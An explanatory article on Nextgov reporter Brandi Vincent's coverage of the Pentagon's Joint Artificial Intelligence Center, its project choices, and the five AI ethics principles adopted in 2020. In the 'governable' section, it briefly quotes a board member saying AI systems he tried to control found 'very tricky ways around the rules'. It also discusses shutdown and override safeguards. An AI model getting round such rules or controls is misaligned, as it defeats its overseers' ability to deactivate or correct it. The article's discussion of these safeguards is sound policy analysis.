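# Brandi Vincent's Nextgov Reporting on the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Pentagon's First AI Ethics Principles

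## Brandi Vincent, Nextgov and the Pentagon's AI center

Brandi Vincent is a journalist who covers military technology in the United States. Until 2022 she worked for Nextgov, a trade news site on government technology, where she covered the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) among other subjects. The Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Pentagon, set up the center in June 2018 to speed the military's adoption of AI. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for its use of AI, and the center became responsible for putting them into practice. Nextgov covered both the center's projects and its work on ethics. Its news stories draw on briefings, conference talks and interviews, and the opinions in them are those of the officials and outside experts who expressed them.

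### Vincent's beat and her stories

Vincent was Nextgov's defense technology correspondent and also produced its podcast, *Critical Update*. She won a 2020 Jesse H. Neal Award for best news coverage, which the Software and Information Industry Association gives to trade journalists. In 2021, the National Press Foundation made her a Paul Miller Washington Fellow. Before Nextgov, she had produced a long documentary and worked at Snapchat and NBC. She grew up in south Louisiana and earned a master's degree in journalism at the University of Maryland.

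The AI center was one of dozens of subjects Vincent covered. In her last months at Nextgov, she wrote about a mobile nuclear reactor, the Pentagon's much-delayed cloud contract, software to predict whether hypersonic weapons would survive bad weather, and an AI program for testing astronauts' gloves on the International Space Station. Route Fifty, a sister site, ran her stories on self-driving shuttles at Yellowstone and on bills about digital identity. Nextgov's readers are federal technology decision makers, according to Careers in Government's *Nextgov* profile. This probably helps explain why its coverage of the center focuses on hiring, buying rules and lines of authority, with little on algorithms.

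In 2022 Vincent moved to Scoop News Group, which publishes several sites that compete with Nextgov. She covered the Pentagon for one of them, FedScoop, and then became a senior reporter at DefenseScoop. She won the Best New Journalist prize at the 2024 Defence Media Awards.

Bylines or outside listings tie these stories on the center, its successor and military AI ethics to her:

- January 12, 2021: Vincent (2021), in *How the Pentagon’s AI Center Aims to Advance ‘Responsible AI Literacy’*, laid out the center's ethics plans for the year. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank whose researcher Megan Lamberth appears in the story, lists Vincent as the journalist.
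- Early 2022: *DOD Debuts Office to Help It 'Move Faster' on Artificial Intelligence* covers two memos on the office that was about to absorb the center. It stands under her name in the archive of Defense One, a sister site that republished some of Nextgov's stories.
- Early 2022: *New Operating System Aims to Speed AI to the Battlefield*, in the same archive, concerns a project within the center's AI and Data Accelerator, then eight months old.
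- 2022, after her move: Vincent profiled Diane Staheli, whom the successor office had recruited from MIT Lincoln Laboratory as its chief of responsible AI.

Four earlier stories are at least as important to the subject, but it is less certain who wrote them. The first, Nextgov's *Pentagon’s AI Center is Developing Tech that Could Revolutionize Disaster Response* (August 2019), describes a project to map wildfires. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) followed that autumn, when an outside panel of technologists and academics proposed the principles that the Pentagon later adapted.

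The other two stories appeared on more than one site. Nextgov's sister site Defense One ran *How the Pentagon’s JAIC Picks Its Artificial Intelligence-Driven Projects* (2020) in January. The news digest i360Gov credited the same text to Nextgov, which shows where the story came from but not who wrote it. The second story, from February 2020, identified Alka Patel as the lawyer the center had hired to lead its work on the principles. It ran as Nextgov's *Pentagon Confirms Alka Patel to Lead the Implementation* and Defense One's *Pentagon Taps Leader to Implement New AI Ethics* (2020). Both versions end by crediting Patrick Tucker, Defense One's technology editor, as a contributor, and neither names a main author.

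None of the four has a byline in the copies now in circulation. All are on Vincent's beat, so she may have written them, but that isn't enough evidence to say she did, and it is safer to credit Nextgov.

### Why the Pentagon founded the center

Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense, gave the order in a memo of June 27, 2018. He assigned the task to Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, who was responsible for its computer systems and networks. The center was part of Deasy's office for its first two and a half years.

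The center's first director, Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (no relation to Patrick), gave the fullest early account of the reasons in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Shanahan (2019) said that AI was going to change the character of warfare and that Chinese and Russian investment in its military uses threatened to erode American advantages. The center's mission was to get AI tools into service faster, spread their benefits across the department and coordinate work that the military services had begun separately.

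Congress had also called for a joint approach to AI in Section 238 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2019, the yearly law that sets defense policy. Shanahan said his office used some of the section's language to define the center's roles. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board, the panel behind the draft principles. He said the board had "a little bit of a role in suggesting and promoting" the center, according to CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*.

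The Pentagon already had organizations working on new technology. *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2019), the U.S. Senate's record of the same hearing, includes testimony from two of them: the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. Shanahan said that, to avoid overlap, DARPA and the rest of the research office would look for the next generation of AI, while the center would give troops and staff AI that already worked and send back what it learned from them. He wanted "early, demonstrable wins", and the first projects included helicopter maintenance and disaster relief.

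The center's formal power was narrow. It was to coordinate every AI project in the department that cost more than $15 million a year, but the Army, Navy and Air Force kept their own budgets and ran their own programs. Shanahan could press them to use common tools, test their systems rigorously and share what they had learned, and he expected a larger role only later, "when properly resourced". To get what it wanted from the services, on ethics as much as on software, the center would depend heavily on persuasion and on having something useful to offer.

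### What came from Project Maven

Much of what the center offered came from Project Maven, which the Pentagon had begun in April 2017. Maven, formally called the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video because analysts could not keep up with the footage. Shanahan ran it until he took over the center.

Maven had also become the best-known case of Silicon Valley refusing military work. Google had a contract to supply the project with AI, and thousands of its employees signed a protest letter in the spring of 2018. In June the company told its staff that it would not renew the contract. The Pentagon created the center that same month, though the timing doesn't show that one event led to the other. In his testimony, Shanahan gave strategic reasons for creating the center and never mentioned Google. He did list "bonds of trust with AI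 leaders in industry and academia" among the things the center needed to succeed. When the Defense Innovation Board published its draft principles the next year, Nextgov reported that they were meant partly to reassure potential partners in Silicon Valley.

The center inherited much practical work from Maven. By Shanahan's account, Maven had produced a first set of data, tools and infrastructure, along with templates for writing contracts, testing systems, assessing them in operation and protecting them from theft or tampering. The center folded Maven's work on surveillance imagery into one of its first large initiatives. It also put some of the tools to nonmilitary use, since software of the kind that searched drone video for objects could search aerial video for fire. Roll Call's *Pentagon using artificial intelligence to track wildfires, study chaos of combat* (2020) likewise traced the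 wildfire project to Maven.

Shanahan also concluded that "there is no substitute for simply embarking on an AI project". He called the center a startup inside the Defense Department and compared it with earlier Pentagon offices that had grown quickly, such as the one that dealt with roadside bombs. But he warned the senators that money and staff alone would not change the institution until more people in the services understood how to use AI.

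### Money and people

Greg Allen, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's chief of strategy and communications, said at a Nextgov conference in August 2019 that the center had had "no money and no people" as recently as January, Nextgov reported. That was a slight exaggeration, since the center had commissioned a study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in December 2018.

For fiscal 2020, which began in October 2019, the Pentagon asked Congress for $208.8 million in research and development money for the center. The same budget line showed nothing for the two previous years. The Department of Defense's budget sheet, *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC)*, projected that the figure would drop to $34.1 million in 2021 and stay there through 2024. Such long-range figures are often placeholders, and by January 2020 Roll Call was already reporting that Shanahan promised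 more money in the 2021 budget.

Two contracts from 2020 give a better sense of the scale. The center awarded Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, a five-year, $800 million contract for its Joint Warfighter program. Deloitte Consulting got $106 million over four years to build the Joint Common Foundation, a cloud platform on which teams across the department could develop AI. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), which recorded both awards, put the whole department's spending on AI contracts in fiscal 2020 at $1.4 billion. That was about ten times the spending of NASA, the next largest federal buyer, and more than a third of what the department had spent on such contracts since 2001. The center accounted for only part of this spending, and the headline value of a multiyear contract includes money not yet spent. Even so, an office that could say it had no money in January 2019 was awarding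 some of the government's largest AI contracts within about a year and a half.

The center's staff is harder to measure because its biggest projects ran on mixed teams of its own people and specialists on rotation from elsewhere in the department. A payroll count would have missed part of the workforce. In January 2021, Patel declined to tell Nextgov whether the team working on ethics policy would grow.

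On January 1, 2021, Congress overrode President Trump's veto of the NDAA for fiscal 2021, which moved the center out from under the chief information officer and had it report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. The law also gave the center authority to buy its own technology, which its leaders had long wanted. Lamberth, the think-tank researcher, told Nextgov that reporting to the deputy secretary would bring the center "more visibility and momentum" and that the buying authority would affect its speed and flexibility. She still expected bureaucratic resistance to slow the adoption of AI, partly because the department was so large and partly because many people in it knew little about the technology.

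### Three directors

Jack Shanahan led the center from December 2018 until June 2020. He had trained as a navigator and flown in F-4 and F-15E fighters, but spent most of his later career in intelligence. He had commanded the 25th Air Force, whose 30,000 people did surveillance and reconnaissance around the world. Unlike other generals with that background, he had already taken an AI project, Maven, from an idea to operational use, and he knew firsthand what happened when a technology company's employees objected to the work. In September 2019, he announced that the center would hire an ethicist.

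Nand Mulchandani, the center's chief technology officer, became acting director in June 2020 and served for four months. He was a software entrepreneur from Silicon Valley. Edwards (2020), in *Nand Mulchandani*, described his plan to fund projects on a venture capital model, with product managers working alongside teams from the center's military customers. As acting director, he announced a "JAIC 2.0" that made joint warfighting the top priority, according to Defense Daily's *DoD’s Acting AI Director Details Refined Business Model, Priorities For ‘JAIC 2.0’*. FedScoop's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC)* page reported that he later left the chief technology officer's post and the Pentagon, saying he might return to government.

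Lieutenant General Michael Groen of the Marine Corps became the second permanent director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in October 2020. He had master's degrees in electrical engineering and applied physics and came from the National Security Agency, where he had been deputy chief of computer network operations. Under him, the center shifted its emphasis toward helping other parts of the military build their own AI. In January 2021, the center's website described his job as supplying technical services, help with purchasing, expertise and best practices to innovators across the department.

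Groen stayed until May 2022. On June 1 the Pentagon merged the center with two other offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Vincent, by then writing for FedScoop, reported on the new office's leadership the same day.

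## How the center chose its projects

In January 2020 Rachael Martin, who led the center's work on automating the Pentagon's business processes, told a forum in Washington how she and her colleagues chose projects. According to Defense One's story on her talk, they asked whether a project would matter to the department, whether the data was ready, whether the technology already existed, and whether they could name people who would use the result. Those four tests help explain what the center built in its first two years and why it later changed course.

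### The four tests

Martin summed up the first test, mission impact, as "who cares?" Her team looked at whom a tool would help and what it would change across the department. A program that spared one office a few hours of typing would fail this test. A dull task could still be worthwhile if done at a large enough scale. In July 2019 Representative Alcee Hastings complained that military death certificates still used offensive terms for race, and the center took on finding such terms in all the Pentagon's forms. Shanahan told Roll Call that a couple of data scientists with AI software had found changes that could save 10,000 hours of work a year compared with doing it by hand.

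The second test, data readiness, covered where the data was stored and whether software could analyze it in its current state. Having a lot of data wasn't enough. Most AI systems of the time learned from examples that people had labeled, and the Pentagon could not send classified images to contractors abroad for labeling, as medical companies did with X-rays. Project Maven collected about 40 million labeled items, which only people with security clearances could label. Martin's test would have ruled out some promising projects that, according to Shanahan, the military services had abandoned because they could not label enough objects.

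Technology maturity came third. Martin wanted tools that were ready to deploy, so a project that depended on an unsolved research problem would not qualify, however valuable it might be. She said many people mistakenly thought the center was a research organization. Its strategy chief, Greg Allen, had explained the center's approach a few months earlier at a conference that Eversden covered for Federal Times. Other parts of the department were comfortable with projects that would take five, 10 or 15 years, he said, but the center looked for things that had already worked in industry because they could be put to use sooner.

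That made sense for Martin's own field. In the study that the center had commissioned, RAND expected business applications to be ready for wide use first and battlefield ones last. But success in industry does not reliably predict success in military use, as Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019) explained in RAND's report, *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*. Commercial search software aims for precision, so that most of what it returns is relevant. An analyst looking for missile launchers in satellite images cares more about recall, the share of all the launchers that the software finds, and will accept some false alarms. Commercial systems also tend to rely on a cloud connection for retraining, which troops may not have. A product that retailers already use widely could therefore need years more work before it is ready for the Army.

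The fourth and last test was whether the center could find people in the department who would use the tool. Martin said her colleagues didn't want to build something and "hoist it on somebody else", and they wanted future users to weigh in at every step. Allen's list from October 2019 had only the first three tests. The center may have added the fourth later, or Allen may have left it out.

### Mapping wildfires

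The best-documented of the early projects is the wildfire tool that Allen described at Nextgov's conference in August 2019. Firefighters in California typically got a new fire map about once a day, and Allen thought the center could provide one about every hour. An aircraft would film the fire, a computer vision algorithm would pick out the frames with active fire, other software would convert the fire's location into map coordinates, and an app would deliver the map to crews on the ground. According to the center's own account, JAIC (2019), firefighters were getting one or two maps a day, often at least eight hours old when they arrived.

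The delay came largely from mapping fires by hand. The California Air National Guard flew drones with infrared cameras, because smoke hides a fire from ordinary ones. Analysts then watched the video, compared it with terrain data, ruled out roads, lakes and flares, and clicked point after point to draw the fire's outer edge. Drawing a single section could take hours, according to *FireNet* (Doshi, Garcia and colleagues, 2019), a paper by staff of the center, the Guard and CrowdAI, the company that built the algorithm.

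Experts from the Guard and the state fire agency first agreed on what counted as burning or burnt ground. CrowdAI's team then had about 400,000 frames of past wildfire video labeled, roughly 100,000 of which showed active fire. The software learned to mark burning and burnt ground pixel by pixel, which is more detailed than sorting frames into fire and no fire. It used a type of neural network that first became popular for medical scans.

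Speed was the hard part. The software had to process more than 15 frames a second on a single graphics processor, and the first version managed five. Doshi and colleagues measured quality with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a scale of 0 to 100, the slow version scored 94. Shrinking the network raised its speed to 22 frames a second but lowered the score to 86. The team recovered most of the loss by feeding the network its own markings from earlier frames, which kept the outline steadier between frames. The final version ran at 20 frames a second and scored 92. A program would get that score if, for example, 92% of the pixels it marked were really fire and it found 92% of the fire. The team reported no comparison with human analysts on the same footage, so the score doesn't show whether the maps got better or only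 faster.

Accounts differ on whether the tool was in service by the end of 2019. Doshi and colleagues described it that October as deployed in production. In Vice's *Spotting Wildfires Is Slow, Manual Work. AI Could Change That*, a spokesperson for the center said that the Guard operated the tool, that it was being "actively tested" and that the manual process would stay as a backup. By January 2020, Roll Call was reporting that firefighters had received live fire locations on hand-held devices, and Shanahan planned to transfer the program to the Guard and local fire units.

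The handover seems to have worked. According to CrowdAI's *Automated Wildfire Mapping* (2022), a set of company slides, the Guard and the state fire agency used the tool continuously through the 2021 fire season. But CrowdAI was describing its own product, and neither the company nor the center published figures on how often crews received new maps, so no public data can confirm whether the tool met Allen's hourly target.

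Martin didn't discuss wildfires in January 2020, so grading the wildfire project on her four tests is only an illustration. The project does best on users, since Guard experts helped define the task, a Guard member coauthored the paper, and the Guard kept using the tool after the center had moved on. It also does well on technology, because the basic network design was already public and the team mainly had to make it faster.

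It is less clear whether the project met the second test, on data. Plenty of video existed, but it was of little use for training until people had labeled it, so a strict reading of the test might have ruled the project out. The tool also depended on one kind of drone. In 2024 an official on a later disaster-mapping project at the National Guard said the process of getting footage was "entirely different for each platform".

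Mission impact is the most debatable. California's 2018 fires killed 93 people and burned more than 23,000 structures, so mapping fires faster was clearly useful, but its value to the Pentagon is less obvious. Shanahan argued that a wildfire resembles combat because both involve a fast-changing scene, large amounts of live data and many agencies to coordinate. Congress may not have been persuaded. According to CrowdAI, lawmakers took disaster response away from the center in 2020. *DOD Partners With Agencies to Use AI for Disaster, Humanitarian Relief* (Vergun, 2020) reported that Pentagon officials were still promoting disaster-relief AI with the Energy Department and Microsoft in August of that year.

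### RAND's critique

The four tests were a sensible way to judge individual projects, but they gave no guidance on what the projects should achieve together. RAND's researchers thought this was a serious gap. They interviewed 68 people in the government, most of them in the Defense Department, and 34 in industry and universities. In their view, the center's mission of spreading AI across the department was too vague to plan around. They wanted a more precise goal and a five-year road map, partly because these would help the center choose and justify its projects.

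RAND also found that the center lacked the authority to do its job, because it could not direct spending or stop a project that didn't fit the strategy. Tarraf and colleagues wrote that the center could catalog the department's AI projects, but that it was unclear how a catalog would help. They had no basis for judging whether its budget was big enough, and worried more about how long the money would last, since the companies they interviewed had needed large commitments over several years to make this kind of change. Most of the center's staff were at first officers on six-month loans, but it had 75 permanent posts for fiscal 2020.

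The center had paid for the study and stood to gain from its conclusion that the center needed more power and money, so the findings call for some caution. But the study also included the views of officials elsewhere in the department, who disagreed about what the center was for and were noticeably less keen on its showcase projects than on the Joint Common Foundation, its planned cloud platform. Shanahan told Roll Call that the critique was accurate. By then, Congress had approved $268 million for the center for fiscal 2020, about $59 million more than the Pentagon's original request.

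### From products to services

As director, Groen moved toward what RAND's interviewees had said they wanted. In November 2020 he said the center would become a service hub for the rest of the department instead of only building products to show what AI could do, according to Defense One's *Pentagon's 'AI Factory' Looks To Distribute Tools Across DOD* (2020), which first ran in Nextgov. He called this "JAIC 2.0", a name Mulchandani had already used for his own plan.

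Groen's reason was that AI had spread very unevenly. Some parts of the department were well advanced, while others "haven't even thought it through yet". He was most concerned with people who could see a use for AI in their work but didn't know how to begin. Besides its cloud platform, the Joint Common Foundation would offer them training, advice on testing, help with contracts and perhaps a catalog of algorithms to reuse. Groen expected simple services in 2021 and more complex ones later.

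Martin's tests had the center pick a few projects and look for users, but under Groen's plan the users would choose the projects and the center would help many of them at once. The change was less complete than the slogan suggested. Groen said that "we will continue to do products", FedScoop reported. Most of the center's budget was by then going to its own Joint Warfighting program.

Helping everyone also takes more computers than helping a few. In his first one-on-one interview as director, Groen told Nextgov that cost was "certainly a limiting factor" and that the center didn't have that big a budget. Defense One, Nextgov's sister site, ran the story as *More Computers Would Bring Military AI Along Faster, New JAIC Chief Says* (2020). Groen said training one algorithm was not very expensive, but more computers, especially graphics processors, would help the center get through the Pentagon's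 huge datasets faster. He expected office tasks to benefit before combat because their data was easier to get.

*Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs*, a later paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, keeps mission, data and user feedback from Martin's four tests and adds computing, technical talent and budget. The budget question also covers whoever will run the tool after the test phase, because the Pentagon often funds development and operation separately. A project could therefore pass all four of Martin's tests and still end because the organization meant to run it had not budgeted for it.

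At a press conference in April 2021, Groen asked whether the center was moving fast enough and said that when he lay awake at night the answer was "no", MeriTalk reported. He also argued that tight budgets were a reason to adopt AI, because the department would need the savings. Nextgov's *JAIC feels pressure to go faster as tight budgets loom* (2021) covered the same remarks.

### The accelerator and the merger

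Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks started the AI and Data Accelerator that summer. It sent small teams to the 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a function such as transport. In Nextgov's *AI Algorithms Could Rapidly Deploy to the Battlefield Under New Initiative* (February 2022), Vincent reported that the center had begun building a joint operating system for these commands, with an "integration layer" that would make it easier to create and share algorithms. Defense One also ran the story, under another headline.

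Groen told the conference Vincent was covering that commanders had all of the problems and "only some capability". His teams had already started helping all 11 combatant commands organize their data. In 2020, messy data had been a reason to turn a project down, but cleaning it up was now part of the center's job. Vincent's story relies on Groen's remarks alone and quotes nobody from the commands. The work he described had just begun, so the headline's "could" suits what the system had achieved so far.

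The center had less than four months left as a separate office. In December 2021, Hicks had ordered a new office, the CDAO, to absorb it along with the Defense Digital Service (a team of software specialists) and the office of the chief data officer. The new office opened in preliminary form on February 1, 2022, and Vincent reported on it that week in a story that also appeared in FCW as *DOD debuts office to help It 'move faster' on AI* (2022). Officials wanted one organization to handle data from collection to use in decisions. They expected a budget of about $500 million and a staff of 200 to 300, but those figures covered all the merged offices, so they don't show how much more money went to AI.

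The merger addressed only part of RAND's complaint. It put data and AI under one leader, which should have helped with the data problems that had made earlier projects fail. But the CDAO began with the powers its component offices already had, and Hicks gave it until May 1 to review them and recommend changes. Even the reporting lines for data were split at first, because the data staff moved to the new office while a 2020 law kept the chief data officer reporting to the chief information officer.

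## The five ethical principles and what they require

In July 2018, a few weeks after founding the center and losing Google from Project Maven, the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethical principles for military AI. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) attributed the request to Defense Secretary Jim Mattis and to the department's fear of more revolts like the one at Google. The board gave broader reasons. It argued that few norms for military AI existed yet, and that near-term choices might decide whether those norms reflected democratic or authoritarian values. It also hoped to repair the Pentagon's ties with universities and technology companies, which is consistent with Klare's account.

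### The study and the vote

The Defense Innovation Board spent 15 months developing the principles. It consulted more than 100 experts, including human rights lawyers, arms control activists, retired four-star generals and winners of the Turing Award in computing. The public submitted almost 200 pages of comments. According to its report, *AI Principles*, the board also held a classified "red team" session to look for weaknesses in the draft. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians then cross-examined it. The board called the process transparent, although Klare pointed out that its three meetings with outside experts were private.

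The Defense Innovation Board's members started with 25 draft principles and cut them to five, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check*. Michael McQuade, a board member from Carnegie Mellon University, said they had heard from people "who believe there is no ethical use of AI", CSET reported.

On October 31, 2019, the board met in public at Georgetown University and unanimously approved the five principles, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019). That morning, it had changed the last principle, "governable". The draft called for an ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that misbehaved but didn't specify who or what would do it. Danny Hillis, a board member and technology entrepreneur, felt strongly that the word "human" belonged there, Breaking Defense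 reported. The board settled on "human or automated disengagement or deactivation".

Nextgov's story on the meeting has the older version, so it omits the compromise. Its wording of the other four principles almost exactly matches the board's final report, so the reporter probably worked from a draft prepared before the vote. The story also makes clear that the board was only an advisory group and that Pentagon leaders would decide what to do with its proposals.

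Nextgov summed up the board's 12 recommendations in a sentence. The board directed four of them to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was to propose how to turn the principles into lasting policy, sort the department's uses of AI by risk, check that offices were applying the principles, and hold a yearly conference on AI safety. The other eight went to the rest of the department and covered a senior steering committee, training, engineering standards, testing methods, performance benchmarks and several kinds of research. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* describes the sorting by risk as one of the most consequential ideas, because it would let the military adopt mature, low-risk tools quickly and be more cautious with the rest.

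Defense Secretary Mark Esper accepted the principles with changes to their wording, and Deasy and Shanahan announced them on February 24, 2020. A later Department of Defense memo dates the adoption to February 21. The principles apply to all of the department's uses of AI, including combat.

### What each principle means

The JAIC published the adopted text in *A Closer Look*. The Defense Innovation Board explained its reasoning in a long supporting document to its *AI Principles*, where it warned that one principle may sometimes override another.

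The **responsible** principle requires Pentagon personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. The board started from the premise that software has no legal or moral standing, so nobody can pass the blame to it. Before a war, the people who design, buy and test a system are responsible. During the fighting, commanders and operators are responsible, and they need to know enough about the system to make an informed choice. Afterward, the military can hold its own people accountable, and the United States can be held accountable as a state under international law.

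**Equitable.** The department must take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". The board avoided the word "fair" because the US military doesn't want its fights to be fair. It also thought some bias was acceptable, since a targeting system should lean toward enemy fighters and away from civilians. It expected the principle to matter most in office work, where software that recommends people for promotion, for example, could learn prejudices from old records. Amazon had dropped an experimental hiring model for a similar reason, after training it on ten years of applications that came mostly from men.

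To be **traceable**, a system must be built so that the relevant staff understand how it was made and how it works, and its methods, data sources and design records must be open to audit. To support this, the board suggested datasheets that record where a dataset came from, how people collected and labeled it, and when to stop using it. It also suggested logging who used a system and why, partly to catch uses it wasn't designed for.

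**Reliable.** Every system must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. Reliability is different from traceability. A fully documented program could still get half its answers wrong, and a neural network could pass every test without anyone understanding how it reaches its results. The board admitted that the Pentagon's usual testing methods were inadequate for systems that go on learning after deployment, because those systems keep changing after they pass.

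**Governable.** The department must design systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that can be disengaged or deactivated if they don't behave as intended. This principle covers the failures that testing doesn't prevent. Hillis said that AI systems he had tried to control had found "very tricky ways around the rules". His colleague Milo Medin of Google suggested putting a simpler device in charge, such as a separate processor with fixed rules that blocks certain actions. But the board did not require that people be able to shut down every system completely. The military already had systems without AI that it couldn't call back after a certain point, and the board worried that a stricter rule for AI could limit the military's options.

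### What the Pentagon changed

Shanahan said lawyers had made most of the changes and that the final text kept "the spirit and intent" of the board's version, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. These are the phrases that differ most:

| Principle | Board, October 2019 | Adopted, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings"; "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | "DoD personnel"; "judgment and care"; "development, deployment, and use" |
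| Equitable | "avoid unintended bias"; "inadvertently cause harm to persons" | "minimize unintended bias" |
| Traceable | "technical experts" | "relevant personnel" |
| Reliable | "domain of use"; "safety, security, and robustness" | "defined uses"; "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| Governable | "unintended harm or disruption"; "human or automated disengagement or deactivation"; "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended consequences"; "disengage or deactivate"; "unintended behavior" |

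In all five, "should" became "will", which turned the board's advice into a commitment. Most of the other changes gave the department more room.

The biggest change to the "responsible" principle is that the adopted wording drops "outcomes". If everyone followed procedure and civilians still died, somebody would have to answer for the deaths under the board's wording, but under the adopted wording the department could reply that its people had developed, deployed and used the system with care. The lawyers may have had the law of war in mind, since it judges commanders on what they knew at the time. Replacing "human beings" with "DoD personnel" makes it clearer who has the duty but leaves out contractors, even though the board had wanted clear lines of responsibility to start with vendors.

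"Minimize" is weaker than "avoid" but more realistic, because no one can remove all bias from a system that learns from data. Cutting the phrase about harm to persons extended the principle to bias that hurts nobody directly, such as a maintenance program that overlooks faults in one type of helicopter, but it also removed any mention of the main reason to worry about bias.

Shanahan said the Pentagon had gone further than the board on "traceable," because "relevant personnel" can include commanders and operators as well as engineers. That seems right, as long as the department doesn't define "relevant" too narrowly. The adopted principle also applies to each system the department builds, while the board had written about the general state of the Pentagon's AI engineering.

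The "reliable" principle replaces "robustness" with "effectiveness", which changes what it requires. A system is effective if it does its job, but to be robust it must keep doing that job when conditions change or when an enemy tries to fool it, say by painting a truck in a pattern that confuses the software. A program can do very well in tests and still be fragile, which is a serious weakness in a war. "Security" may cover some deliberate attacks, but probably not bad weather.

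The changes to "governable" were the most contentious. The Pentagon's version leaves out "human or automated", so it no longer mentions a human and is close to the draft that the board had amended at Georgetown. The Washington Times (2020) nevertheless reported a blanket policy under which a human monitor could override the AI at all times, which is a much stronger promise than the Pentagon made.

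The adopted wording also dropped the reference to escalation. This didn't strictly change the meaning, because "unintended behavior" includes unintended escalation. But the board had included the word because it feared that American and enemy systems might react to each other too quickly for leaders to find an "off-ramp", a political or diplomatic way out of a crisis. Its model for a safeguard was the stock market, where regulators halt trading when prices pass a set limit. The military version might limit the force a system could use or require several approvals. Two opposing systems could each work as designed and still push a crisis toward war. An engineer who checks one of them for unintended behavior might find nothing wrong, and no longer has a reminder in the principle to check how the two interact.

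### A hard case

Software that searches aerial imagery for targets is an obvious test of the principles. Suppose a system scans pictures of 10,000 trucks, 20 of which carry missile launchers. It finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other trucks. I have chosen round numbers, but the pattern is typical of searches for something rare:

Launchers correctly flagged: 0.90 × 20 = 18

Other trucks wrongly flagged: 0.01 × 9,980 ≈ 100

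Only 18 of about 118 flags, or 15%, are right.

Traceability would help the unit find out, for example, that all the training pictures came from deserts in summer. To meet the reliability principle, the department would have to define the use (truck-mounted launchers, in deserts, by day) and test the software for it. Those tests would produce the 90% and 1% figures. But no principle sets a pass mark, so the department would still have to decide whether those figures were good enough.

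Bias is a harder problem. If the software tends to mistake water tankers for launchers, people in villages that depend on tankers are in more danger than their neighbors. Engineers could make the software more cautious, but it would then miss more launchers, which could also kill people. An instruction to minimize bias doesn't specify how many missed launchers are acceptable.

Then the unit moves north, snow falls and the number of flags triples. Under the "governable" principle, it should be possible to detect the problem and shut the software down. That would prevent further bad flags, but it wouldn't stop a missile that someone had already fired because of one.

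An analyst checks the flags before anyone fires. At two minutes each, 118 flags take about four hours. If the commander wants the list in half an hour, the analyst has about 15 seconds for each. The principle requires an "appropriate" level of judgment, and a commander could defend either pace under it.

The vagueness was deliberate. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. US diplomats defended the phrase at an international meeting in 2016, arguing that the right level depends on factors such as the weapon's function, the risk and how close civilians are. The board quoted their defense and kept the standard. The diplomats had a point, because a two-minute rule would make no sense for a ship's crew facing an incoming missile. But those factors don't settle how much checking is enough for a particular system, and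 the principle doesn't require anyone to decide that before deployment.

The board also left open whether an algorithm may ever make the decision to kill. Breaking Defense noted that the first principle could conceivably permit a "killer robot" as long as humans were responsible for what it did. Schmidt, the board's chairman, said there was a line that should not be crossed and spoke of keeping a "human in the loop". But the board acknowledged in its supporting document that humans can't always be in the loop, and none of the five principles includes the limit he described.

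Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, while a Senate committee approved an amendment that would write the directive's requirement for human oversight into law.

### Would the principles have saved Project Maven?

At the February 2020 briefing, Shanahan speculated about what would have happened if the Pentagon had had the principles three years earlier, when Maven began, and had been open about the project. "Maybe we would have had a different outcome", he said, according to AFP's *Pentagon adopts 'ethical principles' for artificial intelligence use* (2020). Combined with what he had said the previous November, his argument runs roughly like this:

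1. Google's employees protested largely because they misunderstood Maven.
2. They misunderstood it because neither Google nor the Pentagon had explained it openly.
3. Published principles and an open explanation would have reassured them.
4. Google would then have been more likely to renew the contract.

FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven* covers a conference where Shanahan blamed misunderstanding for the opposition to Maven. He complained of "wild stories" and insisted that Maven was not a weapons project. Some employees surely had the facts wrong. But in their protest letter they objected to helping the government with military surveillance and "potentially lethal outcomes", which was a fair description of where drone video analysis could lead. People who opposed the work itself would have opposed it just as much after a good briefing, and Maven's warlike official name would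 not have reassured them.

These particular principles probably wouldn't have reassured many of the protesters either. They commit the Pentagon to testing and documenting its AI, but they don't rule out using it to help choose targets. Openness might have helped more, and because Shanahan's argument combines openness with the principles, it doesn't show that the principles would have added much.

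The last step has the best evidence. Fortune (2018) reported that Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, told employees in April 2018 she was sorry the company had signed the Maven contract without ethical guidelines. Kent Walker, a Google senior vice president who shared the stage with Shanahan in 2019, said the company had pressed "the reset button" until it could write its own principles and review process. The lack of principles did matter to Google's managers, but they were talking about Google's own principles, which a Pentagon document would not have replaced.

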